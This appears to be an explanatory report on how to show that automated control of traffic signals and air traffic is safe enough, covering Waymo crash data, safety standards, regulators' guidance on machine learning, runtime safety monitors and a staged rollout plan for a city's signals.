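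The institute's results also varied by place. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Differences in what people report to the police may explain some of the variation. But a city that expected the Phoenix figure and got the San Francisco one would have more than two and a half times as many crashes as planned.

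Other methods give similar results. Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police, and a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among drivers generally. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't rely on a company's mileage. It cannot measure how often the cars crash, but its findings agree with Waymo's about which crashes have become less common. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes and injuries than human drivers on the roads where they ran.

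The evidence on serious injuries is newer and comes from Waymo itself. The company reports that over its 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 48 for human drivers. The count is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right, a count of 3 is consistent with a reduction of about 82% to 99%.

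Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the data for 2021 to 2024. But at the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about half a death in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 58% chance of driving that far without a death. It would still have a 9% chance of driving 220 million miles without one. The national rate is also a rough comparison, since it includes motorcycles and freeways, and Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the study period.

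At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles by about July. Even a perfect record over those miles would combine results from different cities and presumably many versions of the software. It would be reasonable evidence about the service as Waymo has run and updated it, but weaker evidence about how next month's version would drive on a snowy freeway.

### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

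More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each year spent collecting evidence before allowing them leads to more deaths. Kalra had earlier helped to show how long proof would take.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that estimates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars. It relies on the user's assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, and how much people drive. In the simplest case, with 37,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars that were 10% safer than human drivers and did a fifth of all driving would save 37,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 740 lives a year.

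RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. In all 500 futures, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run.

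Much of this result comes from the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. That is reasonable for software that learns from experience, but developers might also learn a good deal from a small fleet or a simulator. The model also starts with cars that really are 10% safer than human drivers, and it doesn't address how anyone would know that. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles. If regulators approve cars that they merely believe to be 10% safer, some may turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers. RAND's article acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached the required level of safety.

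Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and cause more deaths than a delay would. She thought the cars should probably be deployed once they were somewhere between slightly safer than the average driver and nearly perfect. Two driverless programs have since shut down after crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company, which was a possible conflict of interest, but RAND says it did not influence the report.

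The argument is still fairly strong for roads. Human drivers crash so often that a better system would save many lives, and a limited trial can show within a few years whether injuries are falling. Regulators can then expand or stop the service before it accounts for much of the traffic.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between replacing people who often fail, such as surgeons performing difficult operations, and replacing part of a system that already meets its safety target. A moderately reliable machine may do better than the surgeons, but it could easily make air traffic control, which is already very safe, more dangerous.

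Suppose that controllers' mistakes cause one fatal collision every ten years across a country. A computer that took over every flight would have to run for 30 years without causing a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. If it handled only a tenth of the flights, it would need 300 years. But introducing a perfect computer five years early would prevent only half a collision on average, while introducing one ten times as dangerous as the controllers would cause about five collisions in that time.

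Near misses are more common than collisions, so counting them would give a faster answer. But they predict collisions only if the new system's near misses turn into collisions about as often as controllers' do. A computer might have half as many near misses and still cause more collisions if it fails to recover from them.

Waiting can also be dangerous in air traffic control, for example if a staff shortage leaves controllers exhausted. But that is a better argument for tools that reduce their workload than for replacing them, because controllers who are still keeping aircraft apart can limit the damage if a new tool is worse than expected.

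## What evidence besides operating hours should be required?

Operating hours alone can't show that a control program is safe enough, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources. Safety engineers look at what could go wrong, how developers built and checked the program, what limits the harm it can do, and how well people catch its mistakes. For trained AI models, some of the usual evidence doesn't exist, and the standards meant to replace it are still drafts. The best solution so far is to put a simple, separately verified device between the model and the physical world, which works well at an intersection but much less well in busy airspace.

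### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose a city with 500 traffic signals wants a learned program to choose which lanes get the next green light and how long it lasts. Its engineers would first write down that function and its setting, such as city streets with working detectors and no railroad nearby. The safety case would apply only to that function in that setting.

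The engineers then list the hazards, rate how much harm each could do, set a target for each, and attach evidence that the system will meet it. Part of the result might look like this, with invented targets:

| Hazard | Worst likely result | Target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing movements get green together | Deaths | At most once in ten years across the city | Tests of the conflict monitor |
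| Too little clearance time after a yellow | Deaths | At most once in ten years across the city | Inspection showing that the program can't change the fixed times |
| A side street waits so long that drivers run the red | Deaths or injuries | No wait over three minutes | Simulations, then logs from the street |
| A faulty detector hides a queue | Long delays and some risk-taking | Staff notice within ten minutes | Trials in which engineers disconnect detectors |

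A high score in mathematics would not be enough evidence for any of these rows. The targets also need to be set before the trial starts, or the city may be tempted to accept any result.

A safety case can fail if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

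### How severity sets the rigor

Standards require developers to do more work to prevent more severe failures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each level is ten times stricter than the last, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. The city's 500 signals run for a total of 43.8 million hours in ten years. One pair of crossing greens in that time is a rate of about 2.3 per 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 3 range.

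Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware, because parts wear out fairly predictably. Software faults are design mistakes, so for software the standard prescribes design, review and testing methods that become more demanding at each level. The 2010 edition advises against using AI even to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

Aviation has separate standards for software on aircraft (DO-178C) and in ground systems such as air traffic control (DO-278A). Both start from the worst effect a failure could have.

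| Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C level | Matching DO-278A level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | AL1 | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| Hazardous | B | AL2 | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | C | AL3 | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | AL5 | 26 | No requirement |
| None | E | AL6 | 0 | No requirement |

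DO-278A also has a level AL4, which has no airborne equivalent.

Suppose a warning program sounds an alarm if two aircraft are converging, will pass within 5 miles of each other, and are less than 1,000 feet apart in height. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests meet the level A rule for this decision. In one test, all three conditions are true and the alarm sounds. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the alarm stays silent. Developers write such tests from the requirements, so if the tests never reach some line of code, a requirement or a test is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

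This approach depends on rating severity correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. Crashes involving MCAS in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Developers who count on a supervisor to make a failure less severe should therefore have to show that real supervisors catch it.

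### Why trained models fit these standards poorly

The aviation standards assume that somebody wrote down what the software should do, and that an engineer can trace each piece of code to one of those requirements. Neither assumption holds for a trained model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a model's behavior comes from data, and that people can't interpret its numerical weights. An engineer can point to the line that makes an ordinary program wait for 1,000 feet of separation, but can't point to the weights that do this in a neural network.

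Coverage tests also stop being useful for neural networks. An ordinary program follows different branches for different inputs, while a neural network puts every input through essentially the same calculations. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage but reveal almost nothing about how the network will treat other inputs.

Testing every possible input, instead of covering the code, can take too long to be practical. Suppose a signal program receives only the number of cars queued in each of eight lanes, from 0 to 20. That gives 21⁸, or about 38 billion, possible inputs, and a computer that tests 1,000 a second would need 1.2 years. If the program also receives the queues from ten seconds earlier, testing every combination would take about 45 billion years. Most of those combinations can't happen, because queues don't change that fast, but someone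 has to decide which ones can and what the correct output is for each.

Regulators are first considering frozen neural networks, meaning those whose training has finished. A frozen network will normally repeat its answer to the same input, but nobody has specified what it should answer to most of the inputs it could receive. People sometimes blame the problem on randomness, and the web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the AI working group of a European aviation standards body, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues seem to be right to disagree, at least about frozen models, whose outputs they describe as "neither random nor unpredictable".

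This means that developers of trained models can't get credit for the usual evidence, but it doesn't show that the models are less safe than ordinary programs. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a report by the US-based standards body SAE International, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, as a first step toward a new standard.

### What aviation regulators have done so far

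European regulators have begun with general guidance, while US regulators have begun with individual products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished model. Developers must document where the data came from, show that the data fit the intended setting, and keep separate data for testing. They must also estimate how much worse the model could do on new cases than in the tests.

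One standard formula for that estimate says that, with 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate in *n* independent tests by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 tests the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a model that made mistakes in 1% of them could have a true error rate of 2.2%. A margin of one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion tests, though about 3 million are enough if the model makes no mistakes. Either way, the formula assumes the tests are a fair sample of what the model will meet in use.

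EASA has been cautious about where it will accept such evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first reject machine learning in items at levels A and B, and accept only models trained on labeled examples before they enter service. If EASA also excludes machine learning from the most critical ground systems, a program that keeps aircraft apart on its own would almost certainly not qualify.

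In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version of the guidance, expanded to cover reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person may be somewhere else or not involved at all. Comments closed on August 12. EASA had also proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

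In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that people may overtrust or undertrust an AI system, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested asking developers what the system should *not* be used for, and whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong. These are good questions because the everyday argument for computer control leaves both unanswered.

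The detailed technical standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019. Their August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. A supplement on reinforcement learning, the method behind many experimental signal controllers, is due in June 2027.

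In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA favors small steps within the existing safety system. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, saw "no real surprises" in it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will begin with models that stop learning before they enter service and uses where a mistake matters little. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the designers.

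In an early test case, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for a neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and pilots decide whether to follow the suggestions. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could presumably compare its suggestions with the algorithm's. No such algorithm can supply the right answer for every situation in a busy air traffic sector, so this approval is only a small precedent for AI in air traffic control.

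### Traffic lights and aircraft under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic. The maker must then manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. For road traffic, the maker can assess its own compliance. The Act therefore requires much of the material for a safety case, but doesn't guarantee that an outsider will examine it before the system is put into use.

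The Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is a fairly weak requirement, because teaching students about it in Skitka's experiments reduced one kind of error but not the other. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on makers without adequately addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A city that gives one operator 500 intersections to watch can cause overreliance whatever is in the manual. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), "effective" oversight remains hard to define, let alone test for.

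It is now less clear whether a signal-timing program counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyzes traffic flow without triggering changes. These examples come from draft guidelines from May 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of a safety function to exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or optimization.

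A component still counts as safety-critical if its failure would endanger people. A traffic signal program may meet this test even with a working conflict monitor, because its failure can cause long waits that tempt drivers to run a red light. A vendor could argue that the program exists to cut delay and that its failure endangers nobody while the monitor works.

The same regulation delayed the high-risk rules for road traffic systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, also gives the later date for traffic management. The rules will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. However, systems for public authorities, which would include most traffic signals, must comply by August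 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Most of these duties don't apply directly to aviation. The AI Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. EASA's November 2025 proposal is part of that work, and the 2026 regulation extended the duty to more parts of the aviation law. The deadline for AI in other regulated products is August 2, 2028, but the practical deadlines in aviation will depend on the aviation rules.

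### Limiting what the learned program can do

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by not relying on the learned program for safety. In a design called the Simplex architecture, an unproven program runs the system while a monitor checks whether this is still safe. If not, the monitor hands control to a simpler program that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because testing before deployment always misses some situations.

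*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed maneuver, a roll followed by a pull. The paper also describes an approach in which the computer keeps the last trajectory that passed a safety check and returns to it if a new plan fails. The backup program then needs no separate proof of safety, because the system checks each of its plans before relying on it.

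Splitting the job in this way makes the evidence much easier to collect. Demonstrating the city's target of 2.3 dangerous displays per 100 million hours from operation alone would take about 131 million failure-free hours, or 30 years with all 500 signals. Suppose instead that the learned program asks for crossing greens no more than once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor misses no more than one such request in 4,400. The combined rate is

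1/10,000 × 1/4,400 ≈ 2.3 per 100 million hours.

Engineers can check the program's share by running it for 30,000 hours without a failure, and the monitor's share by introducing about 13,000 deliberate faults on a test bench. The monitor's logic is simple enough that they can also inspect it. But multiplying the program's failure rate by the monitor's chance of missing a failure is valid only if whatever makes the program fail doesn't also keep the monitor from detecting it. The faults on the bench also have to resemble real ones.

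EASA may not give full credit for such a design. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency won't lower a machine-learning component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. This policy sensibly guards against vendors who say that something else will catch the mistakes, but it also reduces the incentive to build a good monitor.

The monitor needs a rule it can check. It can check "no crossing greens" by measuring a few voltages, and a limit on waiting time with only a clock and a working detector. "Keep aircraft 5 miles apart" is harder, because the monitor has to predict where the aircraft will be, perhaps from the same radar data as the program. "Notice when a pilot sounds frightened" is barely specific enough to be a rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use.

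The monitor must also act while the backup can still work. Two aircraft flying head-on at 8 nautical miles a minute approach each other at 16. If pilots need *t* minutes to respond and get 1,000 feet apart in height, the monitor has to step in before the distance falls to

5 + 16*t* miles,

which is 21 miles if they need one minute. At that distance, the learned program may already have had a perfectly good plan to turn one of them a little later. A cautious monitor will often interrupt such plans, while a more permissive one may act too late.

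In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. Monitors in such designs usually can't use the learned program's output, but they allow it under conditions that they show preserve safety. This could reduce needless interruptions, but engineers would have to confirm that the real system meets those conditions.

A safe fallback is the hardest part to provide for aircraft. An intersection can return to its old timing plan or, if that fails, to flashing red. In a sector with 15 aircraft, there are 105 pairs to keep apart, and a turn that separates one pair can endanger another. A backup that could handle all of them would be a complete air traffic control program, and engineers would again have to prove it safe. The alternative is to admit only as many aircraft as human controllers could take over at short notice,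 which gives up much of the extra capacity automation might have offered.

### From a simulator to the street

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that went from a simulator to a real road, where it sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Engineers blocked forbidden choices in advance and added safety guards that could override the remaining choices. In the six months from March 2024, the system made about 35 million decisions.

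Preliminary data showed a promising 26% fall in the crash rate, although mistakes with speed limits are less dangerous than mistakes with traffic lights. The learned program was in control for up to 98% of the time and the guards for the rest, so the crash figures describe the two together.

For traffic signals, much of the evidence still comes from simulators. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than with fixed timings and 34.4% less than with detector-driven ones, and describes its approach as suitable for real-world deployment, but its simulation covered a single intersection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that many studies test programs on much the same traffic they trained on, and compare them mainly with fixed timings instead of the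 adaptive systems that cities use.

The city with 500 signals could introduce its program in four stages. In every stage, the signal controller keeps the yellow and clearance times fixed, and the conflict monitor stays in place. The thresholds are examples.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Stop if | Test of the supervisors | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Shorter waits than with the current signals, even when detectors fail | Any wait exceeds three minutes | Find planted faults in a simulator | Repeat all tests and add new ones |
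| Running unseen | A year of decisions on live data | The program asks for a forbidden display | Measure how well staff catch faults in the old system | Replay the year's data, then run unseen for a month |
| Advice | Results of accepted plans and reasons for rejected ones | Red-light running rises by 5% | Catch bad plans mixed in with real ones | Run unseen again before giving advice |
| Limited control | Crashes, red-light running and overrides, at ten intersections and then more | A dangerous command reaches the lamps | Unannounced drills | Run unseen again, then restart at ten intersections |

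The city should choose some of the simulator scenarios itself and keep them secret from the developer, who might otherwise tune the program to the test. It should also check the longest wait on each approach, not just the average.

The program can first run alongside the old system, reading the live detectors and recording its choices while the old system still controls the signals. With 500 signals, this test would provide the 30,000 hours needed for the program's share of the target in two and a half days. The city should still run the test for a year, because two and a half days wouldn't include snow, a marathon and a power cut. Even a year of this testing can't show how traffic would respond to the program's choices.

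If the program fails, engineers should find the cause before restarting the count, and the record should include every attempt. A program with a 5% chance of passing by luck has about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries.

The evidence should also include a measurement of how well staff catch faults before the program starts giving them advice. Without that baseline, no one can later tell whether the program has made them less alert.

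People can't approve every green light. If 500 signals each need a decision every five seconds, people would have to approve 100 decisions a second. In the advice stage, the program therefore proposes timing plans for an hour or a day, and an engineer accepts or rejects them. Good plans are useful evidence, but planning differs somewhat from the job the program will do later.

Red-light running gives a faster warning than crashes do. Suppose the city tries the new plans at 50 intersections and keeps the old ones at 50 similar intersections, with about ten violations a day at each intersection. In two weeks, each group will have about 7,000 violations. If violations are independent, the groups would typically differ by less than 2% by chance, so a 5% rise would stand out. Weather and local events add variation, so a real trial might need to run longer.

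The city can test the engineers by mixing deliberately bad plans with the real ones and having software block any bad plans they approve. If they catch 54 out of 60, their true detection rate is probably between 80% and 95%. The city can compare this with its earlier measurements, and reduce the workload or change the display if the engineers have got worse. The test also defines "effective" oversight in a way that an inspector could check.

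Limited control should begin at about ten intersections on slow roads, away from hospitals and railroads. If a command breaks a rule or fails to arrive, the signal returns to the old timing plan, and the conflict monitor can still switch it to flashing. Ten signals will accumulate 30,000 hours in a little over four months. In unannounced drills, managers switch a signal to its old plan and time how long the operator takes to notice.

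The city should not run the new program on more signals than its staff could handle if every copy failed at once. If six technicians each need half an hour to reset a flashing signal, restoring ten takes an hour, but 500 would take almost 42 hours. Leaving some main routes on the old program would keep ambulances moving during the repairs.

The rule on updates may be the hardest to keep. Each retrained version has to run unseen again and then restart at ten intersections, with the previous version ready to be restored. That takes at least five months, which rules out monthly updates. A developer will probably complain that the city is running an outdated model, and the new one may indeed be better.
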